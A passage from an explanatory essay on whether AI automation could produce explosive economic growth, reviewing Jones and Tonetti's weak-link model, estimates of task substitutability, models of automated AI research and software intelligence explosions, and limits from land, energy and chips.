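(Jones and Tonetti give 18 per cent for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 19.) All of these are one-time gains in the level of output, not permanent increases in its growth rate. A 50 per cent gain spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth during that time.

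The figure for cognitive work is surprisingly low for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, partly because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all the other tasks fixed. If AI did all the cognitive work for free, the people who used to do it would look for other jobs. Suppose they moved into the remaining human work, doubling the number of people there, and did it as well as those already in it. Output would then rise by 48 per cent at σ = 0.3, instead of 19 per cent, and would double at σ = 0.5. Accountants would not quickly become good nurses or electricians, so the real figure would probably lie in between for some years. This movement of workers also explains why Erdil and Besiroglu got a hundredfold gain from automating nine tenths of tasks at σ = 0.5, where the formula here gives only a tenfold gain.

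Jones and Tonetti also leave out research at this stage. Infinitely good cognitive workers would include scientists and robot designers, who would very likely find ways to speed up physical work. The formula is best read as the gain from unlimited cognitive work before anyone uses it to invent anything.

### Three long-run cases

The discussion so far has assumed that the set of automated tasks stays fixed after one big change. Jones and Tonetti also describe three possibilities if the set keeps growing.

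If machines can never do some tasks, say 5 per cent, output can still rise a great deal as they take over the other 95 per cent. But once those automated tasks cost almost nothing, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5 per cent a year, so growth would end up well below today's rate. Nearly all income would go to workers, because only their work would still be scarce.

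If machines instead take over every task by some date, people no longer limit output. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, as in the kind of economy described earlier, but the machines also keep improving, so growth explodes.

In a case in between, people always have something left to do, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti have built examples of this in which growth explodes and others in which it doesn't. In their main version, capital's share of income settles at about 36 per cent. Workers keep most of the income while doing a shrinking share of the tasks, because each remaining task becomes more valuable.

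An economy in which only people can do 5 per cent of tasks has the opposite future to one in which machines can do them all, and it would be difficult to know in advance which one we have. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, the growth paths for the three cases look the same for 75 years.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to explain past growth in the United States. A firm switches a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines go on improving much faster than the people would have. TFP growth is therefore

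the improvement of people and everything else + capital's share of income × the machines' lead

where the lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

In US private business, TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35 per cent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people and everything else together contributed at most −0.1 per cent a year, while machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The faster improvement in machines thus accounts for all of the TFP growth. The official figures credit better education separately, so it does not count here as an improvement in people. Jones and Tonetti think that a graduate today, without a computer, would probably not be much better at writing an essay or inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950.

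They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did but would have taken over no new ones. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, whereas it reached 42 per cent by 2023. Further improvements in machines would then have added little to growth. On this calculation, at least 87 per cent of the TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened.

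Losses are smaller in individual industries. Stopping automation in agriculture in 1950 would have removed 28 per cent of its TFP growth. For the other industries, the hypothetical stop is in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. It would have removed 20 per cent of TFP growth in computers, 50 per cent in both retail and software, and 57 per cent in motor vehicles.

This finding supports both sides. It suggests that making existing machines better at the tasks they already do would soon stop producing growth, which is consistent with the weak-link argument. But it also suggests that growth has come mainly from moving machines into new tasks, which an AGI would do faster than any earlier technology.

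### Asking ChatGPT about 1950

The calculation requires the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency collects. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes a report on them. They asked it to list essential tasks in each industry that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then had it estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

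According to the answers, machines' share of tasks in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

They also assume that the tasks machines take over next use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that stay with people. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People's ability to walk and see evolved over millions of years, whereas they did not evolve to play chess. If this is right, machines first take over the tasks that people do slowly and therefore at high cost.

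Their results for private business vary with σ and with the rate of automation:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | no figure |

All of these are minimum estimates. A loss of more than 100 per cent means that TFP would have fallen.

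The main conclusion holds for values of σ between 0.1 and 0.5, but not if machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. In that case, the machines' minimum lead nearly vanishes in private business and becomes negative in software. Jones and Tonetti do not report the lost growth for this case, but a lead of 0.1 points would guarantee a loss of only a few per cent of TFP growth. The true loss might be much larger, but it could no longer be established from the data. An error of that size seems quite possible, since ChatGPT had to judge such things as how automated "management of the factory" was in 1957.

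The figures come from a draft of 29 March 2026, which Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary, and they have already changed considerably. In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), they set σ at 0.5, which gave a main estimate of lost growth of 134 per cent, or 45 per cent with the automation rate halved. In a talk the following month, they put automation's share of past growth at around half, according to a summary by Balsinde (2026), also titled *Past Automation and Future AI*.

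### How easily one task makes up for another

Nobody can observe σ directly, but Jones and Tonetti argue that it must be lower than economists' estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. When wages rise, a firm can shift towards tasks that need less labour and also hand some tasks to machines. Those estimates include both responses, while σ covers only the shift between tasks.

Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such estimates that supports an average of 0.3, and two other studies that estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They reason that each of these is a ceiling for σ. But if σ were as high as 0.7, infinitely productive cognitive work would multiply output by about 2.6, even if nobody changed jobs. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March, and the blog Bayesian Investor, discussing the paper in July, quotes 0.2. With these values, automating all cognitive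 work would raise output by 50, 19 and 11 per cent respectively. There is good evidence that σ is below 1, but not much certainty about how far below.

The falling income share of computers also suggests that σ is below 1, as does the demand for radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. As Jones notes, there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. They also do more than read scans, and faster scan reading makes the rest of their work more valuable.

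Past values of σ may no longer apply once firms reorganise around AI. When one part of a process becomes almost free, firms look for ways to redesign the process to use more of that part and less of the rest. For example, a restaurant can switch to takeaway boxes, although the model assumes it must always wash dishes. Redesign takes time, so estimates based on a few years of data may understate how easily tasks replace one another in the long run.

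*AI and Scale* (2026) provides some evidence that the elasticity changes, but in the opposite direction for the later stages. It models computer vision, AI that interprets images, and its elasticity is between labour and AI rather than between tasks. Training such a system for a task costs a lot up front, so big firms, which can spread the cost, adopt it before small ones. The model projects that by 2035 computer vision will reach 23 per cent of US firms, which will employ 60 per cent of workers. Over that period the elasticity falls from above 1 to below 1. If other kinds of AI follow the same pattern, early experience would make workers look easier to replace than they later prove to be.

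Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises several more doubts about using past data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise the productivity of machines on all tasks in a fixed pattern. But real inventors choose their work based on profit, and because of the cost disease, investors most want to automate the task that is holding back the rest. If AI made legal research free and electricians remained scarce, a growing share of spending would go to electricians, and the reward for inventing a robot electrician would keep growing.

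Coey also questions the assumption that a person or a machine does each task alone. An AI that finds the fault in a building's wiring makes the electrician faster without replacing anyone. If AI helped people this way with most of their remaining tasks, those tasks would no longer improve slowly, and the 0.5 per cent a year that Jones and Tonetti assume would be too low. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is vastly easier than building models that include them. Even so, both changes would make weak links less of a constraint without requiring AI more intelligent than people.

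### When no human-only task is left

By definition, an AGI that can do all cognitive and physical tasks leaves no task that only people can do. Cunningham therefore argues that anyone who points to a remaining human bottleneck is describing a world before AGI. He thinks Jones and Tonetti predict modest growth because they expect AGI to be decades away, and he would like to know why they are so confident of that. Coey similarly proposes adding "digital workers" to the model as a third kind of input, which investors can multiply. The slow improvement of human labour would then matter much less.

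In their model, as the critics also argue, growth explodes when machines can do everything more cheaply than people, whatever the value of σ. Jones also expects growth to accelerate once the vast majority of weak links are gone. The theory of weak links describes the period before full automation, and both sides could accept it while disagreeing about how long that period lasts.

If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, the share that people do will shrink but never reach zero. At the historical rate of 1.7 per cent, it would fall from 19 per cent in 2023 to 5 per cent in about 2100. At 4.2 per cent, the rate Jones and Tonetti found in the computer industry, it would reach 5 per cent in the mid-2050s.

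The blogger behind Bayesian Investor objects to this extrapolation. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them, and they track individual machines each learning a single job. A system that carries what it learns from one task to another could take over many tasks together. He expects robots that do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and thinks this prediction explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones about growth. Jones's favourite counterexample is the self-driving car. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later most cars still need a driver. Neither argument is conclusive. The self-driving car shows that the last part of a task can take decades to automate, but for most of that time its engineers didn't have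 general-purpose AI.

*Why Humans Are Probably Not Headed for the Glue Factory*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, objects that the critics' arguments depend almost entirely on calling AI a perfect substitute for labour, which hides large differences between tasks, industries and workers. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the definition as a forecast, because defining AGI as able to do every job gives no reason to think that anyone will build it soon. But the objection doesn't answer Cunningham, who asks only what would follow if someone did.

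The work left for people also depends on what kind of AGI arrives. If it can do only cognitive tasks, the weak-link argument applies in full. Jones and Tonetti name five kinds of work that they expect people to do for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Of these, rewiring mainly needs a capable robot. Negotiating is cognitive work, so even a purely cognitive AGI should be able to do it, unless the other side insists on meeting a person. Sport stays human only because spectators want it to.

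An AGI that can do a task may still be too expensive to use for it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out when this would leave physical work to people. If the supply of computing power has an upper limit, people can keep an essential physical task because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people will keep such a task only if it is impossible to automate at any price. It is hard to think of a task like that, since human bodies already do all the essential physical tasks. Expensive robots could therefore keep growth down for a long time, but a permanent limit would have to come from something else, such as customers who will accept only a human.

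## Would automated research turn fast growth into runaway growth?

Most of the gains described so far come from doing existing work with more or better machines. An AGI could also do research, including research into automating the tasks that limit the rest of the economy. This might speed up growth, and the extra output could fund more research, which might speed up growth again. Whether this cycle strengthens or weakens depends on how many ideas the extra research produces and how much further research those ideas make possible.

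### What extra research buys

Economists describe research with an idea production function. Jones and Tonetti use this one:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

R is research effort, Q is the stock of ideas found so far, and q is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the number of new ideas per year. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. A positive φ means that old ideas help people find new ones, and a negative φ means that the easy ideas have already been found and the rest take more effort.

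Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, based on a 2020 study by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to R/Q³, so when the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy ideas from AI research. Developers removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and nobody can make those discoveries again.

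Suppose research effort grows by 3 per cent a year, which on these values keeps ideas growing by 1 per cent a year. AI then doubles research effort overnight, after which effort grows by 3 per cent a year again.

| Years after the doubling | Growth of ideas | Ideas compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | the same |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% higher |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% higher |
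| Eventually | 1.0% | 26% higher |

When a one-time rise in research effort doubles the growth rate, the extra ideas make the next ones harder to find, and growth gradually returns to its original rate. The rise therefore leaves output higher but doesn't permanently speed up its growth, and the full gain takes decades to arrive.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In its most extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. Research effort is also 32 per cent higher, because the economy spends the same share of output on research either way. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 per cent, but by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 per cent higher, partly because ideas build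 up slowly.

The effect is small largely because the example above assumes that research grows only in line with output. If research effort instead rose tenfold overnight, and nobody duplicated anyone else's work, ideas would be 31 per cent ahead after five years. A company that can run a million copies of a good researcher might achieve a tenfold rise in some fields.

Korinek and Jones's model also leaves out feedback from new ideas to AI progress. In the model, new ideas make people better at their tasks, but they do not help AI take over more tasks or improve at the ones it already does. Korinek and Jones choose the pace of AI progress separately for each scenario, so that pace already includes any self-improvement by AI. They say that this is why their model cannot produce a singularity, and that its research effect is probably a lower bound.

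### When ideas pay for more research

AI could restore the feedback from ideas to research that faded around 1900. New ideas could make the economy richer, and it could spend the extra output on AI researchers and their equipment. New ideas could also improve AI itself, so that it does more research with the same computers.

Growth runs away only if each round of progress leads to a larger one. If a 1 per cent rise in research effort produces ideas that eventually raise effort by another 2 per cent, the rounds get bigger, but if those ideas raise it by only 0.5 per cent, the rounds shrink and growth settles down.

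Jones and Tonetti call the size of each round relative to the one before it Φ, and calculate it as

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θₗ + θₖ × s/(1 − s))

Here θₗ is the percentage by which people improve at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent, θₖ is the same percentage for machines, and s is capital's share of income. The factor s/(1 − s) is larger than s because better machines raise output, and some of the extra output goes into building more machines.

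For private business as a whole, a 1 per cent increase in research produces a third of a per cent more ideas in the long run. Each 1 per cent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 per cent better at their tasks and machines 4.13 per cent better. With capital's share at about 36 per cent, that raises output by 2.85 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in research therefore raises output by a third of 2.85 per cent, or 0.95 per cent, so each round of gains is slightly smaller than the last.

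Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which every machine improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have. An extra 1 per cent of ideas then makes machines about 10 per cent better, and Φ is 2.06, so each round is about twice the size of the last.

### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti simulate both cases from 2020 on, with machines doing a growing share of the work of producing goods and finding ideas. The table shows their results when the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

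| | AI continues past patterns | Every machine improves as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long run | rises towards 19% | income becomes infinite before 2060 |

If AI continues past patterns, people notice very little for a long time. Average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than constant growth would have made it, a gain of about 0.3 percentage points a year. In the computer case, income explodes unless some essential tasks always need people.

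The 19 per cent comes from the formula Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1 per cent a year. The result is extremely sensitive to Φ when Φ is close to 1. Long-run growth would be 9 per cent at a Φ of 0.90 and 4 per cent at 0.80. Jones and Tonetti also give a rough way to calculate Φ from the speed of past automation. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that method would put Φ at about 0.57 and long-run growth at 1.3 per cent. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to the distant future. Its forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to Φ, because when Φ is just below 1 the economy takes a very long time to approach its long-run growth rate.

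Even with a Φ of 2.06, an explosion would take decades. Jones and Tonetti show this with a simple equation in which the growth rate of income X is proportional to X^(Φ−1). At that value of Φ, each doubling of income slightly more than doubles the growth rate. An economy that starts at 4.2 per cent a year needs nearly 12 years for its income to double the first time, less than 6 for the next doubling and less than 3 for the one after that. All the doubling times add up to about 22 years, at which point growth explodes. From a start of 2 per cent, it would take about 47 years. Φ determines whether growth explodes, but the date also depends on the initial growth rate.

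Weak links slow the explosion further. After 20 years, growth reaches 38 per cent a year in the simple equation but is still just under 10 per cent in the full simulation. Machines need about 40 years to remove enough weak links for income to explode.

The economy is not on the computer path now, since that path starts at about twice the actual growth rate. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect a mixture of them. That seems reasonable if AI resembles earlier machines. But both cases are based on decades when people did nearly all the research, even in the computer industry, so they are weak evidence about what happens once machines do it.

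### When one field speeds up another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek divide research into sectors and let discoveries in one raise the productivity of research in the others. For example, better AI might help engineers design chips, which would then run more AI. Automation strengthens both this technological feedback and an economic feedback, in which higher output finances more research. Whether growth explodes depends on their combined strength, so it could happen even if each feedback is too weak to cause it alone.

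*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, states the condition more plainly. Growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In the paper's calibration, this happens once AI does about 13 per cent of tasks.

That threshold is surprisingly low, and it depends on setting σ, which measures how easily one task makes up for another, at exactly 1. If AI does 13 per cent of equally important tasks and σ is 1, every doubling of the AI workforce raises output by about 9 per cent, however large the workforce already is. If σ is 0.3, even infinitely many AI workers would raise output by only about 6 per cent in total under the weak-link formula. The feedback then dies out because extra AI workers soon add almost nothing.

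Davidson and his co-authors accept this. In the World Commerce Review column, they call bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI and say that the 13 per cent threshold is calculated by assuming there are none. But they show that automating new tasks fast enough can make up for the drag from bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti also think that growth explodes if machines take over the slow tasks quickly enough, so the two groups disagree less than it seems from the headline numbers.

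### Software alone, or the whole economy

Discussions of runaway AI are often about a software-only intelligence explosion, which is narrower than runaway economic growth. In such an explosion, AI writes better AI software, which then writes still better software, while the supply of chips stays the same. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, gives as its central example the full automation of research and engineering at the leading AI companies.

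AI could also improve itself by designing better chips or by building more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives subjective estimates of the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The two chip loops would presumably be slower than the software loop, though, since factories take years to build.

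AI software research needs computing power rather than patients, greenhouses or particle accelerators. Automated researchers need it to run, to test their ideas in experiments and to train the resulting models. With a fixed supply of chips, these uses compete with one another.

Research in the rest of the economy has more varied bottlenecks. Researchers testing whether a cancer drug extends patients' lives have to wait to see how long the patients live, even if a million AI scientists designed the trial. Materials researchers need furnaces, which somebody has to maintain. But a growing economy can buy more laboratories and build more chips, which a software-only explosion rules out by definition.

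### Better researchers and more of them

The usual test for a software explosion is whether AI algorithms have historically improved faster than research effort has grown. If they have, AI researchers who run on those algorithms should be able to keep progress accelerating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies this test and concludes that software has probably been improving fast enough, and that fully automated research might then produce dramatically better AI within months.

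Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that research does not always divide neatly among many workers. When researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next, they can't run both at once, however many of them there are.

Tadepalli objects that the usual test treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. The test implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power.

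An explosion requires both the AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks and gains no AI labour. Tadepalli measures each by its return, which is the number of times it doubles when total research effort doubles. For capability, the quantity that doubles is the most research that people could support with unlimited AI help. Both returns have to be above 1 for an explosion.

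Tadepalli pools four estimates, which suggest that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at the leading companies have multiplied by about 2.4 a year. The efficiency return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two growth rates, 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07, which is just above the threshold of 1. Tadepalli also collects other published estimates for software, whose central values lie between 0.8 and 4.

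Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of task that AI can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the improvement to software rather than to more computing power. The capability return is then

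(rate at which software shrinks the human-only share) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

If σ between research tasks is 0.61, this comes to 3.45, far above the threshold. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, it would be about 1.9.

The high return relies on a strong assumption about how research time divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli estimates this division from 96 tasks in METR's tests, and finds that each doubling of the task length AI can handle lets it take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. Four doublings, which take less than a year and a half, would leave people with under 3 per cent of the work they started with. That is hard to believe, because real research probably contains more very long tasks than METR's list does. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates about 30 per cent of the remaining work and the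 capability return is about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

To allow for such uncertainties, Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the draws, but Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, since the ranges only span the published evidence. The more useful finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. An explosion never occurs when the rate of efficiency improvement is in the slowest fifth of its range, and occurs 85 per cent of the time when it is in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

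The model also omits the case in which AI does all of AI research. It counts the computing power that runs the automated researchers, but not the computing power they need for experiments.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Those experiments could stop a software explosion even if AI researchers were excellent and nearly free. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an AI that can fully replace a human AI researcher, and ask how easily research labour can make up for scarce computing power. The answer depends on another elasticity of substitution, this time between labour and computing power. In terms of λ and φ from the idea production function, they derive these conditions for an explosion:

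| Elasticity between computing power and labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

γ is the weight of computing power in research. If the elasticity is above 1, careful thought can replace experiments, and an explosion requires only that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. Whitfill and Wu think this is at least possible. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next proportional improvement easier. If that were true, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, so Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible.

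The elasticity estimate comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which suggests an elasticity of 2.58. On this estimate, a software explosion could happen.

But the companies may have bought more computing power because their models were getting bigger and each experiment needed more of it. Whitfill and Wu repeat the estimate using the number of experiments near the size of the best current models instead of the amount of computing power. The elasticity becomes −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

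The data cannot show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

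Whether automated research would lead to runaway growth depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at one thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu's conditions don't change if researchers' ability to extrapolate from small tests is fixed. But if AI researchers kept getting better at it, the compute bottleneck would keep loosening, and the model would understate the potential for runaway growth.

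Genewein and colleagues note that in the physical world, this kind of self-accelerating growth usually bends into an S-shaped curve, because some friction slows it long before it reaches infinity. AI has only begun to automate AI research, so nobody knows whether growth would slow after a modest improvement or an enormous one.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, as Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research. Others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, or AI that develops its successor without people. AI already meets the loosest definition, but the effect on growth depends on how strong the feedback is.

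AI companies have begun to publish evidence on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work. Anthropic does not yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. Tadepalli notes that each company reports different statistics, and that nobody knows whether these are the ones that matter most for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

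Favaro and Wright came closer to measuring capability in Tadepalli's sense. In 2026 they divided Anthropic's work on developing its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. But they published only the totals, not the tasks or their individual ratings, so Tadepalli could not use the data.

Whitfill and Cunningham consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their model, and they call their estimates of its parameters very loose. They discuss several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. AI might also become good at improving algorithms, or at research generally, without improving as much at other work. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.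 They also think AI companies could release much more of the data needed to reduce this uncertainty, and they list what to publish.

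## Would resources, tastes or weak demand set a limit?

If machines could do every cognitive and physical task, a shortage of workers would no longer limit economic growth, but a shortage of land, energy or customers still might.

### When land is the only fixed input

Land is the usual example of a fixed input, which is one that investment can't multiply. Suppose land and natural resources earn a share φ of all income and machines earn the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, those shares stay constant, and 1 per cent more machines raises output by (1 − φ) per cent. If better technology adds g per cent a year, and output and machines both grow at a rate x, then

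x = g + (1 − φ)x, so x = g/φ

With g at 1 per cent and φ at 10 per cent, growth settles at 10 per cent a year. If land earned 20 per cent of income, growth would settle at 5 per cent.

The same formula roughly matches present growth if labour is the fixed input. Jones and Tonetti put productivity growth at 1.2 per cent, and dividing that by labour's share of about 65 per cent gives 1.8 per cent, close to the long-run growth of income per person. If machines replaced workers and only land, with its 10 per cent share, stayed fixed, the same productivity growth would give growth of 12 per cent.

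An economy could take generations to reach this steady rate. In the earlier example, people invest 20 per cent of output, 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, and a unit of capital produces one unit of output. With φ at 10 per cent and g at 1 per cent, growth starts at 14.5 per cent and is still about 12 per cent fifty years later. If a unit of capital produces only 0.4 units, as it does in the United States now, growth starts below 4 per cent and reaches only 6 per cent after fifty years.

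The limit is much tighter if land is a weak link, with σ below 1. Land's share of income, φ, then rises as machines accumulate. As φ approaches 100 per cent, growth of g/φ falls towards g, or 1 per cent a year. Without better technology, output would have a ceiling. If land starts with a tenth of income, even unlimited machines could raise output only tenfold at a σ of ½, or 2.7 times at 0.3. Still, a tenfold rise over 15 years would mean growth of 16.6 per cent a year, so output could grow very fast for a decade or two before nearing even a low ceiling.

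People have often found ways around scarce resources. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell cites farming, which needs less and less land, and energy, which has come in turn from animals, coal, oil, gas and sunlight. This suggests that land limits growth less over a century than over a few years. An economy that doubled every three years would have less time to find substitutes, though it would also have more researchers looking for them.

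### How much room the planet has

Erdil and Besiroglu think land, energy and capital are the inputs most likely to hold back an automated economy. They put world energy use at 4 × 10¹³ watts and the sunlight reaching Earth at 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 1,100 times as much. Elsewhere in the paper they say people use 0.01 per cent of the sunlight, which would make the ratio 10,000.

Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 1,360 watts per square metre of the planet's disc, while people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of energy. But clouds reflect some of that light, most of the rest falls on oceans, and solar panels convert only about a fifth of what hits them. Panels covering all the land on Earth might therefore supply a few hundred times the energy people use now.

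Land would run out sooner. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If they had to expand in proportion to output, they would fill all of it in 44 years at 10 per cent growth and in 16 years at 30 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that there is room for output to grow about a hundredfold even if nobody learns to use resources more efficiently, and that growth could be explosive if full automation took 20 years or less. (A hundredfold rise over 20 years is 26 per cent a year, slightly below their own threshold of 30 per cent.)

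They also estimate the risk of a limit nobody has thought of. Since farming began, growth has sped up about thirtyfold, and they count one new obstacle in that time, slow population growth. From this, a standard rule for predicting rare events gives a 40 per cent chance that another obstacle appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. They think the true chance is substantially lower. One past obstacle is very little to base a probability on, so the 40 per cent mostly reflects the choice of rule.

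### Electricity, chips and robots

Data centres can use sunlight only after someone builds the panels and power lines. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so Cunningham's first 100 million AGIs, at one chip each, would draw 70 gigawatts, about 15 per cent of average US electricity use. After three yearly doublings, they would need more electricity than the country uses today. More efficient chips would reduce this, and chips could in principle improve a great deal, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts. But at close to present efficiency, the number of AGIs could not keep doubling each year for long without an enormous expansion of the grid.

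Chips are already scarce. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that an H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. Better AI models have made each chip more valuable, even though there are now more chips.

The supply of computing power is particularly important in a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, which *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* extends. Restrepo has AI eventually take over all the work that is essential for growth, after which long-run growth depends on how fast computing power grows. The extension adds essential physical tasks that only people can do. If these have a weight of β in production, then

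growth = (1 − β) × growth of computing power + β × (growth of the workforce + growth of its productivity)

Output grows by 10.5 per cent a year if computing power grows by 20 per cent a year, β is a half, the workforce stays the same size and workers improve by 1 per cent a year. This formula assumes a σ of 1 between cognitive and physical work. With a lower σ, the physical tasks would eventually slow growth towards 1 per cent. Both versions take the 20 per cent growth in computing power as given, though sustaining it would require more chip factories and power stations.

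An AGI that could do physical tasks could build those factories and power stations, including the factories that make robots. How fast they multiply depends partly on how long they take to build. Suppose each machine does enough work in a year to make another, but the new one starts working only after a delay, and none wear out.

| Delay before new machines start work | Growth if every machine builds machines | Growth if a fifth of them do |
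|---|---|---|
| None | 172% | 22% |
| 1 year | 76% | 18% |
| 3 years | 42% | 14% |
| 5 years | 30% | 12% |
| 10 years | 19% | 9% |

Erdil and Besiroglu say that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. In this example a delay reduces growth more, but growth stays in double digits unless the delay is very long. The more doubtful assumption is that a machine can make another in a year, counting all the mining, smelting and chipmaking.

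*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring explosive industrial expansion and a century of technological progress in under ten years. They expect less of a speedup in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, so AI might design a better robot long before anyone had tested it and built a factory for it.

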